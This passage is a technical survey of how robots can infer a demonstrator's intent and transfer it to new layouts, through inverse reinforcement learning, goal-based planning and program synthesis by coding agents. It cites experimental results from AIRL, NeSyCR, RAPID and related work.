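The oldest way to represent a demonstrator's intent is as a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward the demonstrator was pursuing, and planning or ordinary reinforcement learning then finds the behaviour that maximises it in the new configuration. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace this inference problem back to 1964, when Kalman asked whether an observer could work out an optimal controller's cost function from its behaviour.

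The difficulty is that many rewards explain the same demonstrations, and some of them stop working as soon as a wall moves.

### Fitting a reward to demonstrations

To infer a reward, a learner needs an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. The usual one is the maximum-entropy model, in which a trajectory becomes exponentially more likely the more reward it earns. If the environment has no randomness, the probability of a trajectory τ is:

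P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. On the example table, suppose each step has a reward of −1 until the block is in the tray. The direct route takes 6 steps, for a total reward of −6. A detour that goes one unit up and later comes back down takes 8 steps, for a total of −8. The direct route is therefore e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the detour. If the reward were −2 per step, it would be about 55 times as likely. The model describes a demonstrator who is mostly competent but makes occasional mistakes.

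Fitting means finding the reward under which the recorded demonstrations are most probable. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive how to adjust the reward's parameters θ to increase J, the logarithm of that probability:

∂J/∂θ = E_demo[Σ ∂r/∂θ] − E_model[Σ ∂r/∂θ]

The first average is over the demonstrations and the second is over the trajectories predicted under the current reward. Suppose the only unknown is the penalty per step, w. If the demonstrations average 7 steps and the predicted trajectories average 30, the derivative with respect to w is −7 + 30 = 23, so w should rise. It stops rising when the predicted average is also 7.

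In general, the procedure is as follows:

1. Start with an arbitrary reward.
2. Find the best policy for that reward, by planning or reinforcement learning.
3. Run the policy and record how often it visits each state and takes each action.
4. Raise the reward where the demonstrator goes more often than the policy, and lower it where the policy goes more often.
5. Return to step 2 until the two match.

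### Rewards that agree only in the training environment

Even a perfect match does not determine the reward. One source of ambiguity is reward shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Φ can be any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a trajectory that never ends, almost everything cancels:

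Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot change its starting state s₀, so shaping adds the same amount to every course of action and the best policy stays the same. This holds in any environment.

A problem arises when a learner assigns the shaped reward to actions instead of their results. Suppose Φ is minus the number of steps from the block to the tray, and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. Including the penalty of 1 per step, the shaped reward is 0 for moving the block closer, −2 for moving it away and −1 for a push that does not move it. In the demonstrated layout, pushing right at (4,5) always moves the block closer, so the learner could store a reward of 0 for that action.

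Then someone puts a small wall immediately to the right of (4,5). The block can still reach the tray by going one unit up, four right and one down, and the original reward favours this detour. Under the stored reward, the detour's first step incurs a penalty of 2 while pushing against the wall incurs none, so the best policy is now to push against the wall forever.

Cao and colleagues give a formula for all the rewards that fit a demonstrator's policy π in one environment:

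r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, λ controls how randomly the demonstrator acts, and v can be any function of the state. Because the formula contains the training environment's transition function T, these rewards produce the same behaviour in that environment but can produce different behaviour once T changes. On a grid with 100 cells and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy determines only 300 of them, because the probabilities in each cell must add up to 1. This leaves one free number per cell, however many demonstrations the learner sees. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes this to the problem itself rather than to any particular algorithm. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, which are usual for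 robot arms.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), learns the reward and the shaping with two separate networks, g and h:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s))

D is the discriminator, which is trained against the policy as in GAIL. If training succeeds, D is ½ everywhere and f equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. On its own, f would be a poor reward for a new environment because it only rewards what the demonstrator did in the old one. But g depends only on the current state, so it cannot represent a reward for pushing right. The network h represents the value of reaching good future states, which leaves the reward itself in g. To transfer the intent, the researchers discard h and train a new policy on g.

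Fu and colleagues prove that g matches the true reward, up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some third state, or if a chain of such links connects them.

The last condition can fail in a simple grid. If every action moves the block exactly one unit, the cells alternate like the squares of a chessboard, and no link connects a black cell to a white one. Adding c to the reward of every black cell and subtracting c/γ from that of every white one then leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The condition holds if the block can also stay where it is. Cao and colleagues found that the original condition was not precise enough about actions, because in a random environment the agent also needs enough actions with different effects. If only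 one action is available, for instance, watching the agent reveals nothing about its reward.

Restricting g to states also limits which intents AIRL can represent. An intent to push gently, for example, concerns the action, so g can represent it only if the state includes the force.

### A moved wall and two disabled legs

Fu and colleagues tested whether the learned reward transfers in two simulated environments. In the first, a point has to reach a goal in a small maze. The way around the wall was on the left in training and on the right in the test. In the second, a four-legged robot called the ant learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. They trained a new policy in each altered environment, using the reward learned in the original one. For comparison, they copied GAIL's policy over unchanged. The scores Fu and colleagues report are averages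 over five runs, and higher is better:

| Method | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, reward depends on state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state and action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAIL, policy copied directly | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

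In the maze, AIRL's state-only reward worked almost as well as the true reward. On the ant robot, it reached only 41% of the true reward's score, but the robot learned a new way to move, turning to face forwards and crawling on its hind legs. The other methods, apart from training on the true reward, did not get it to move forwards at all.

The comparison with GAIL is not quite fair, because its policy got no training in the altered environments. AIRL with a state-action reward is a better comparison. It was retrained there, just as the state-only version was, but still did about as badly as GAIL's copied policy, so retraining alone does not explain the state-only version's success. A state-only reward was not enough either, since GAN-GCL, an earlier method that scores whole trajectories, failed with both kinds of reward, though it had already struggled to learn the original tasks.

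Later results mostly support the maze finding but make the ant result look less certain. *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeated both tests. The state-only version scored −8.07 in the maze and 175.5 on the ant, compared with −19.3 and 46.1 for the state-action version. *f-IRL* (2020) reports 232.5 on the ant for a newer method, but it compares that method's best run with AIRL's original average of 130.3. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports failing to get the altered ant to walk again, and suggests that the particular leg sizes in Fu and colleagues' test may have made relearning easier.

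The state-only restriction can also harm performance when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, AIRL scored 891.9 with the restriction and 1,839.8 without it.

### How many environments, and how different

Demonstrations from several environments can determine a reward even if it depends on actions. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine it up to a constant, provided they differ sufficiently. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two environments do not differ enough if adding one shaping term in the first and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same wrong reward. A second environment can help because it can rule out rewards that fit the first. For example, a reward of 0 for pushing right at (4,5) explains the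 demonstration on the open table, but not that of a person who goes around the wall.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this into a computable test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each environment and each action a, the test forms the matrix I − γTₐ, where I is the identity matrix and Tₐ contains the transition probabilities under that action. It stacks each environment's matrices vertically and puts the two stacks side by side. The demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the resulting matrix has 2n − 1 linearly independent columns, where n is the number of states. All 100 randomly generated cases in their experiment passed, as did a pair of 100-cell grids that differed only in how often the agent moved at random (20% or 40% of the time).

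The test always fails if the state includes something the agent cannot influence, such as the wind. An extra reward on windy days would not change what the agent should do, so no behaviour could reveal it, and getting it wrong does no harm. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition. A reward learned in two environments is certain to work in a third if and only if demonstrations from the third would add no information about the reward. In a windy grid with 400 states, they could not determine the reward from any number of demonstrators, but four demonstrators with different winds were enough to find the best policy for any other wind.

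All this assumes that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly the test can mislead when the learner has only a limited number of demonstrations. Its example has a good state and a bad state. Actions have no effect in the first training environment and a tiny effect in the second. This pair of environments passes the test, but the demonstrator acts almost at random in both, so the opposite of the true reward fits the demonstrations nearly as well as the true reward does. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the good state, an agent that optimizes the reversed reward leaves it.

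They therefore measure how different two environments are by an angle, θ. In a simplified picture, the rewards that fit one environment form a line, and the true reward is where the lines for two environments cross. Limited data blurs each line into a band. If the bands cross at a wide angle, they overlap only in a small area around the true reward. If they are almost parallel, the overlap is long, and a reward far from the true one can fit both environments. This gives a bound on the loss ε in any new environment:

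ε = ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

Here ε̂ is the larger of the two demonstrators' shortfalls from optimal behaviour under the inferred reward, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. Dividing by sin²(θ/2) multiplies the error by 4 when θ is 60 degrees and by about 365 when θ is 6 degrees. With demonstrations from only one environment, the guarantee covers only similar environments.

In a grid where one demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind, stronger winds increased the angle, and the inferred reward transferred better to a south wind. However, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour used 1,000 to 1,000,000 demonstrations from each demonstrator. They acknowledge that the constants tend to make the bound very loose, so it is more useful for comparing pairs of environments than for predicting how many demonstrations a robot needs.

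### Choosing where to demonstrate

If the environments matter this much, it makes sense to choose them deliberately. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) found that a small number of environments is enough if the experimenter can design them freely. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) considers the more realistic case where the learner can only choose from a fixed set. Its method first requests demonstrations in each environment in turn, then picks the environment where the best policy depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

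They tried this on 100 random mazes with three goals of different value. A version that skipped the first phase needed only 20 demonstrations to match the result of 100 spread evenly over the mazes. It often chose mazes in which the demonstrator could not reach any goal. These mazes are informative because a demonstrator who wanders randomly in one evidently does not prefer any non-goal cell.

In another experiment, Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations in environments with 20 states, then tested it in 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, for two sets of ten training environments. In the even set, all the environments differ from each other to a similar degree, while in the uneven set, some are much more alike than others.

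| Method | Training environments | Loss, even set | Loss, uneven set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward inference | Chosen by the learner, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward inference | Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inference | One | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning | One | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| RIME | Several | 4.91 | 24.47 |

Inferring a reward from one environment worked worse than cloning the demonstrator's actions in that environment, even though the reward-based method could compute a new policy for every test environment. On the even set, most of the improvement came from varied demonstrations. RIME, which trains a single policy to imitate demonstrators in several environments, reduced the loss from 15.05 to 4.91 without transferring a reward. On the uneven set, variety did not help RIME, and reward inference with well-chosen environments was clearly the best method. The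 environments were tiny, however, and reward inference assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

### When the goal moves

This theory applies much better to moved walls than to moved goals, because moving a wall changes the transition function but not the reward. In their experiments, Villin and colleagues built the reward from a separate number for each state and each action, and all the mazes in a set had the same goals. In the table example, a reward like this would be tied to the tray's old position, (8,5), so the robot would still move the block there after the table was rearranged.

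The reward will only work with a moved tray if it depends on something like the distance between the block and the tray. A person can choose this feature by hand, but doing so already supplies much of the intent. Otherwise the learner has to discover the feature from demonstrations with the tray in different places. Adding the tray's position to the state is not enough by itself, because the theorems assume that the learner knows what the demonstrator would do in every state, including those with the tray elsewhere.

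Even with the right features, the layout affects what a learner can infer about the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids that arrange the same white and grey cells differently. A reward taught in the first grid works in both, but teaching only in the second leaves the reward ambiguous, so it can fail in the first. For example, if no short route in a layout crosses a grey cell, the demonstrations cannot show how far the demonstrator would go to avoid one.

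### The cost of starting from a reward

A reward indicates which outcomes are better, but the robot still has to find movements that achieve them. If it has a good model of its environment, it can plan. Otherwise it has to practise in the new layout, as the ant did, and the test is then no longer zero-shot. Ho and Ermon developed GAIL partly because they thought inferring a cost function and then optimising it was indirect and could be slow. Fitting the reward already requires a new policy after every adjustment, although adversarial methods such as AIRL save time by improving the policy only slightly each time.

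Errors in the reward can also carry over into the new policy. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan et al., 2026) addresses this by solving for the old and new environments jointly instead of settling on a reward first. Small errors in the first environment then affect the result much less. Tests in a sepsis treatment simulator confirmed the paper's analysis.

A robot that works from camera images also needs a network to compute the reward from those images, and this network can learn the same shortcuts as a policy. It might reward any block on the right-hand side of the table, much as the CoinRun agent's critic assigned high value to the wall instead of the coin. Optimisation can make these mistakes worse because it searches for whatever the network scores highest, including images the network overrates. AIRL's transfer tests did not cover this problem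 because the agents received positions and joint angles instead of images.

However, people can check a reward before the robot moves. Fu and colleagues plotted the learned reward for every position in their maze. On the rearranged table, an engineer could compare the rewards for a block at (3,9) and at (8,5) to see whether the empty spot scored higher. If the reward network takes images as input, the engineer would first need pictures of the block in both positions, taken, for instance, in a simulator or after placing the block by hand.

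## Intent as a goal condition or a program

Goal conditions and programs leave a robot less to work out in a new layout than a reward does. A planner can turn a goal condition such as "block in the tray" into a list of steps, and a robot can run a program directly. But people usually have to supply more in advance: the statements a goal may contain, the rules for each action, or the instructions a program may use. Much recent research aims to reduce this preparation.

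### How a planner uses a goal

A symbolic planner represents a scene as a list of true statements. Each statement applies a predicate, such as "in" or "empty", to particular objects, for example in(block, tray). Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the statements it makes true or false. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current scene to the goal.

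Suppose someone has moved the tray on the example table to (3,9) and left a cup in it. The goal is in(block, tray). The robot can slide an object into a container if the container is empty, and it can take an object out of a container. The planner can work backwards from the goal:

1. Only sliding the block into the tray makes in(block, tray) true.
2. This requires empty(tray), which is false because of the cup.
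3. Taking out the cup makes empty(tray) true, and the robot can do this immediately.
4. The plan is therefore to take out the cup and then slide the block in.

The planner derives the step of removing the cup from its rules, even though no demonstration included it. The plan contains no coordinates, because the robot looks up the tray's position only when it carries out each action, so the same plan works wherever the tray stands. A planner can therefore cope with means changes as well as movement changes, but only if its rules cover them. If the tray has a high rim and the rule for sliding does not account for rims, the planner will still propose sliding the block, and the robot will fail.

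### Subgoals reached by accident

The simplest way to get a goal from a demonstration is to list everything that is true at the end, but that list can include results the demonstrator wasn't aiming for. In one of the kitchen videos in *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning*, a person moves a cracker box into the storage area and then moves a bowl onto the stove. The person may have wanted the box in storage, or may have moved it only because it was in the bowl's way. The actions are the same in both cases, so a list of them isn't enough to tell which is true.

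The paper's method therefore examines how each object moved:

1. Track the position and orientation of every object, and cut the video into segments in which the person moves a single object.
2. For each segment, note which statement became true, such as in_storage(cracker_box).
3. Check whether the move also cleared a path that another object needed later.
4. If it did both, work out which of the two better explains the object's path.
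5. Combine the intended statements into a goal, leaving out any that only prepared for a later one. For example, the bowl has to be on the stove for cooking, but the person may want it back on the worktop afterwards.

Step 4 assumes that people move things efficiently. It scores each explanation g as follows:

P(path | g) ∝ exp(−C(s→q) − C\*(q→g)) / exp(−C\*(s→g))

C(s→q) is the cost of the path the person moved the object along, from its start s to its end point q. C\* is the lowest cost of getting from q or s to any place that satisfies g. Suppose cost is distance. The edge of the storage area is 1 unit from the box, but the box has to move 3 units before the bowl can pass. The person moves it 3 units, which puts it in storage and out of the way. "Wanted it in storage" scores exp(−3)/exp(−1), or about 0.14, because a much shorter move would have been enough. "Wanted it out of the way" scores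 exp(−3)/exp(−3) = 1. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the second has a probability of about 88% after the move.

When both conditions hold at the end, the actual path contributes the same amount to both scores in this formula and cancels out, so the method favours whichever condition required the longer move. This is a weakness because the method would reach the same conclusion if the person had carried the box to the far end of the storage area, which an observer might well take as a sign that the box belonged there.

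The researchers recorded 96 demonstrations of 24 cooking tasks in a mock-up kitchen. In every task, an object blocked one of the main steps, and in half of them the goal also included a new place for that object. The table shows how well different methods recovered the goal. Precision is the share of the listed statements that belonged to the goal, recall is the share of the goal's statements that the method listed, and the last column is the share of goals that were exactly right:

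| Method | Precision | Recall | Exact goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything true at the end | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Every statement achieved along the way | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Graphical model | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Path efficiency, ignoring cleared paths | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Full method | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.47 |

Considering cleared paths raised the share of exactly correct goals from 0.29 to 0.47. The full method still got more than half of the goals at least partly wrong, even though it only had to choose from a known list of statements. It also excluded videos in which the tracking lost too many objects.

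The paper calls the last column a success rate, but that test involved no robot. The researchers showed the transfer to a real kitchen only through examples. In one, the person in the video moved a sugar box out of the way before cooking spam. The robot's kitchen also contained a sugar box, but the robot left it alone because it was not blocking anything. An intent-level representation should produce this behavior, but a few examples do not show how often it does.

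### Starting from a different situation

In a blog post on learning from one demonstration, the Stanford AI Lab compared planning with two earlier approaches on stacking blocks in an arrangement not seen in training. Neural Task Programming trains a network to break a task down into progressively smaller subtasks, and it reached 62% at best when it learned from video. Neural Task Graphs first turns the video into a graph of the possible orders of steps. It improved on this by about 30%, but its success rate was around 10% after 50 training tasks, or 5,000 demonstrations. The planning approach infers only the goal and leaves the rest to a planner. With fewer than 50 training tasks, it did much better than Neural Task Graphs.

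The planner needs less data because people have already written down much of what the other systems must learn, such as the rule that a robot's hand must be empty before it can pick something up. Such a rule applies to every task with the same kinds of action. The weak point is recognising which statements are true in an image. The blog post calls this step brittle because an ordinary planner treats every statement it receives as true.

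Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-to-Robot Imitation with Symbolic Planning in a Unified Latent Space*, connect a planner more closely to a neural network. Their network links camera images, the robot's joint positions, and predicates such as on(x, y) and holding(x), so it can estimate any of these from the others. It converts a video of a person and an image of the robot's scene into predicates. The planner finds the intermediate states between these two sets of predicates, and a second network produces the joint movements that lead from each state to the next.

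They tested this on a real arm with three cubes, a ball and a ring. In one trial, the person put the ring on the ball, but the robot was already holding a red cube, so it had to put the cube down first. The table gives the success rates by the number of subtasks. Picking up an object counts as one subtask and placing it as another, so three or more mean that the robot had to take steps beyond a single pick and place:

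| Subtasks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With planner | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Without planner | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The planner made no real difference unless the task needed a step that the demonstration lacked, in which case it largely determined whether the system succeeded. Ma and colleagues stress that these results are preliminary. They tested the system on five familiar objects with two demonstrators, compared it only with a reduced version of itself, and defined the planner's rules by hand.

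### Where the predicates come from

Without a predicate for an empty tray, the planner cannot take the cup into account. Researchers have therefore tried to learn predicates from demonstrations. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) does so using pretrained vision-language models, neural networks that answer questions about images. Users supply the predicates needed to express goals, such as InsideContainer and WipedOffTable, and the system learns others that help it plan. Users can then give it new objects of familiar types, a new starting state and a new goal. However, each training demonstration comes with its goal written out, so the learned predicates help the robot reach a goal but not infer what a demonstrator wanted.

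*Symskill* (2025) learns predicates and movement skills together and needs fewer than ten demonstrations. It criticises methods that cut demonstrations into pieces and rejoin them, because these methods reproduce a fixed sequence of subtasks without learning which subtasks depend on which.

According to *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), a learned neural network predicate is hard to interpret, and a vision-language model can be unreliable when it judges a complicated predicate in one step. The paper proposes building complicated predicates from simple ones with logical rules. On the example table, "the tray is available" might mean that nothing is in the tray and nothing stands between the tray and the block. A model can judge each part more easily than the whole, and the system then combines the confidence in each part.

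Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Demo-to-Code via Neurosymbolic Counterfactual Reasoning*, go further and get both the predicates and the rules from one demonstration. Their system, NeSyCR, works like this:

1. A vision-language model describes the key frames of the video as lists of objects and relations between them.
2. For each pair of successive frames, it proposes an action with preconditions and effects that would explain the change.
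3. A conventional program for checking plans simulates these actions and rejects any that do not lead to the next frame's description.
4. In the new scene, the checker simulates the demonstrated steps again and finds those that no longer work.
5. The vision-language model proposes steps to add or remove, and the checker tests them until the plan reaches the demonstrated result.
6. The vision-language model translates the plan into code for the robot.

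In one real-robot test, the person in the video sorted objects into two parallel drawers. The robot's drawers were at right angles, so neither could open unless the other was closed. NeSyCR recorded this as a precondition and alternated between the drawers. It succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for the next best methods and 0% for Demo2Code, which writes code from the demonstration without adapting the procedure. The margins of error suggest only about eight trials per method.

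The simulated tests were much larger, with 440 scenarios. These are the success rates, in per cent, when both the robot and the arrangement of objects differed from the demonstration:

| Method | Simple tasks | Medium tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo2Code | 30.0 | 20.0 | 7.5 |
| Statler | 67.5 | 52.5 | 32.5 |
| NeSyCR | 80.0 | 65.0 | 47.5 |

Statler also keeps a symbolic record of the scene but has no separate program to check its plans. Removing the check in step 3 cut NeSyCR's success rate on medium tasks from about 68% to 34%. Even with the check, NeSyCR's performance dropped sharply when the new scene required more than about three extra subtasks.

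NeSyCR takes its goal from the last state of the demonstration. Unlike the kitchen system, it has no explicit test for results the demonstrator reached by accident. If the demonstrator moved a cracker box into storage only because it was in the way, NeSyCR might put the box there in every new kitchen.

### A computer for tabletop concepts

Some intentions are awkward to write as a fixed list of statements about named objects. "Put the second object where the first one was" refers to a position the first object has already left, and "arrange the small circles in a ring" applies to any number of circles. A program can express both because it can store positions and repeat steps.

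*Beyond imitation* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Lin and colleagues, 2019) represents such concepts as programs for a simulated machine called the visual cognitive computer. The learner sees a few pairs of simple images, each pair showing a tabletop before and after a change, and has to find a program that turns every "before" image into its "after" image. The machine has an eye that can fixate on a point, a hand that can push objects, and a workspace for imagined objects. It stores the objects it sees in order of their distance from the fixation point.

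All programs consist of 24 basic instructions. Some direct attention to a colour or shape, step to the next object, or move the eye. Others move the hand, grab or release an object, imagine an object, or repeat a series of steps for every object that currently has the machine's attention. For example, this is how a program makes the object in the middle touch the other object on the table:

1. Attend to the object nearest the fixation point, which starts in the middle.
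2. Move the hand to this object and grab it.
3. Switch attention to the other object.
4. Move the hand towards that object until the two collide.

This works in any layout with two objects. It would also solve the table example, with the block as the grabbed object and the tray as the target.

The search also found less obvious uses of the instructions. One concept required moving the middle object to the right edge and putting another object in its old place. The program kept the eye fixated on the old place to mark it until the hand returned with the second object. For the ring, the program imagined a large circle, which appears in neither image, and pushed the small circles towards it. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues note that a demonstration might be a poor way to teach this concept, because the intermediate stages give few clues to the final shape.

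### Searching for the program

Trying every possible program is hopeless. Even without counting choices of colour or shape, 24 instructions allow about 63 trillion sequences of ten. The researchers' software could search a million programs in about ten minutes on one processor core, so trying all of these would take roughly 1,200 years. Some concepts needed much longer programs. The method therefore alternates between finding programs and learning what successful programs look like:

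1. Try all very short programs and keep the ones that solve a concept. This provided 16 programs to start from.
2. Count how often each instruction follows each other instruction in the solved programs, and turn the counts into probabilities.
3. Search for new programs in order of decreasing probability, up to a fixed limit, and keep those that reproduce all the examples of a concept.
4. Recalculate the probabilities with the new programs included, and return to step 3.

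The probability of a program x with L instructions is:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + Σ log p(xᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ)

For instance, if "grab" usually follows "move the hand to the object" in solved programs, the search tries this combination early. The method also gives combinations it has never seen a small probability, so it can still try them. When a program causes an error, such as by trying to grab something that isn't there, the search skips all longer programs that begin the same way.

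Modeling the order of instructions was essential. When the model recorded only how common each instruction was, the search found at most seven new concepts within a limit of one million programs. When it recorded how likely one instruction was to follow another, the method learned 525 of the 546 concepts. The method can also turn frequent sequences into single new instructions, but this added only one more concept.

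Many instructions also need an argument, such as the colour to attend to. Small neural networks predict these arguments from the images. *Beyond imitation* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Lin and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the networks receive the "before" image and its difference from the "after" image. If only green objects have moved, for example, the program probably has to attend to green. The researchers produced the training data by running all valid programs of up to six instructions. Without these predictions, the search learned only 150 concepts, and none of its programs had more than 12 instructions.

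Finally, a teacher could point to where the eye should fixate, which the networks could not predict. With a limit of 400,000 programs, this raised the number of learned concepts from 148 to 524. With all these aids and a limit of one million programs, the system learned 535 of the 546 concepts.

### What the programs achieved

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues tested each learned concept on 50 new images with different backgrounds and with objects that varied in number, appearance and position. Every program produced the correct result on every image. MAGICAL's cloned agents, by contrast, scored close to zero on most tasks when the layout changed. However, those agents had to learn both vision and control from ten demonstrations, whereas the programs ran on a machine that already had both abilities.

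The system could also learn the wrong concept. In one case, the intended concept was to move the yellow triangle to the middle, but the first examples also fitted a program that moved whichever triangle was nearest the middle. With three examples, the search settled on a wrong program, and a fourth example corrected it. The table demonstrations were ambiguous in the same way, and searching through programs doesn't remove that ambiguity. Around five examples were enough for most of the concepts the researchers examined.

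The researchers then ran five of the concepts on two robot arms with real objects, such as fruit and foam blocks. A UR5 arm succeeded in more than 90% of trials and an older Baxter robot in about 70%, with poor grasps causing most of the failures. The researchers used only scenes in which the program gave the right result in simulation, so these figures measure how well the robots carried out the programs.

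Three limits matter for imitation learning. First, the learner saw only before-and-after images, which leave out the demonstrator's movements. It therefore had nothing to mimic, but it also could not tell whether someone took care to push a block around a fragile spot. Second, the researchers supplied the vision system and a model of how objects move and collide. Third, they designed the 24 instructions by hand for objects that slide on a table. The learner would not be able to handle the tray with a high rim, because no instruction lifts an object over an obstacle.

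### Code written from one demonstration

Language models that write code loosen all three limits. They can work from videos, call general vision software, and write in an ordinary programming language instead of one with 24 instructions. But much of their success has depended on ready-made functions such as "grasp this object". *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models and found that success rates fell when the researchers removed such functions. Letting the models run their programs, check the results and try again recovered a substantial part of the loss.

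In RAPID, Liu and colleagues have a coding agent write these functions, based on one video of a person and a short description of the task. The agent divides the video into phases and writes a test of success for each. It also rebuilds the scene in a simulator and varies the objects' size, position, weight and friction. It then writes a function for each phase and revises the function until it passes that phase's test in all the varied scenes.

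A function such as "flip the object against a wall" specifies which objects it needs, how they must be arranged and what the result should be, rather than a fixed movement. An optimiser then searches for a suitable movement in a simulation of the current scene. The connections between phases are also computed for the current scene. After a flip, for instance, the program uses the object's actual landing position to compute how far to push it. In a new scene, the agent only has to assign objects to roles, which takes a few seconds.

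Liu and colleagues tested this on eight tasks in which the robot had to push, flip or topple an object before grasping it. Each task had 50 new scenes with different positions, shapes and materials. RAPID succeeded in 75.9% of the scenes, compared with 53.2% when the agent had practised only in the reconstructed scene. CaP-Agent0, the agent from *CaP-X*, succeeded in 14.6%, although it received the true success signal and could revise its program in each test scene. It often wrote fixed distances and timings into its code. Varied practice scenes did not help CaP-Agent0, so variety was useful only when the program could express relations between objects.

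Letting the same agent interpret the demonstration and write the test is risky. If the agent wrongly infers that the person wanted the block on the right side of the table, a program that puts the block there will pass the test, and more simulated practice will only make the program better at putting it there. Liu and colleagues guarded against this in their evaluation with a separate success test hidden from the agent, but a user at home would not have one.

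They also ran RAPID on LIBERO-PRO, where moved objects had defeated most VLAs. The table gives the success rates with objects in new positions, in per cent:

| Method | Object suite | Goal suite | Spatial suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 17 | 38 | 20 |
| CaP-Agent0 | 22 | 26 | 12 |
| ASPIRE | 98 | 81 | 51 |
| RAPID | 100 | 67 | 83 |

ASPIRE, another coding agent, had ready-made movement functions and 15 practice scenes per task. RAPID had no such functions and no more than one practice scene. The results are strong evidence that programs can handle layout changes that make learned policies fail. But they provide little evidence about inferring intent from demonstrations, because the coding agents received written instructions and no demonstrations.

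*Encore* (2026) addresses this gap by giving a coding agent either three demonstrations or none, while keeping everything else the same. It argues that demonstrations mainly guide the agent's search by showing strategies that the agent can transfer to new layouts and combine for new instructions. Demonstrations may also show task details that appear in only a few frames and are missing from the written description. However, the benefit depends on how the agent receives the demonstrations. An earlier system given the same demonstrations as raw files of recorded movements did not measurably improve.

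### Code fitted to fifty demonstrations

Code can also directly replace a neural policy. In *Pixel Code Policy*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 50 demonstrations of each task and asked for a program that reproduces the recorded actions. The agent divided the task into stages, decided what to measure in the camera images, such as the position of a hole or the direction of a pin, and fitted formulas that turn these measurements into movements. It developed the program on some of the demonstrations and checked it on the others. The finished program uses no neural network and takes less than 19 milliseconds to choose its next movements.

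On 15 real-world tasks, these programs succeeded 84.7% of the time, compared with 41.7% for π0.5 fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. The gap was largest in tasks that required precision (81% against 24%) or memory (91% against 34%). It was smaller on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks (78.2% against 70.7%).

These programs are closer to behavioural cloning than to RAPID, since the agent judges them by how well they match the demonstrator's actions. They still capture some of the demonstrator's purpose, because they check whether each stage has had its intended result. In one task, the robot had to put a toy back whenever a person removed it. The demonstrations contained at most three rounds, but the program continued for ten minutes and retried when a grasp failed. In another task, the program tracked a ball hidden under a cup through many more swaps than any demonstration contained.

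When the robot had to insert a pin into a small hole, programs written from 1, 10 and 50 demonstrations succeeded 0%, 50% and 95% of the time. With only one demonstration, the agent could not tell which visual features would remain reliable when the objects moved. RAPID needs only one demonstration because large pretrained vision models and practice in simulated scenes provide the missing variety. It also attempts a different kind of task, so the two results do not show which approach needs less data for the same task.

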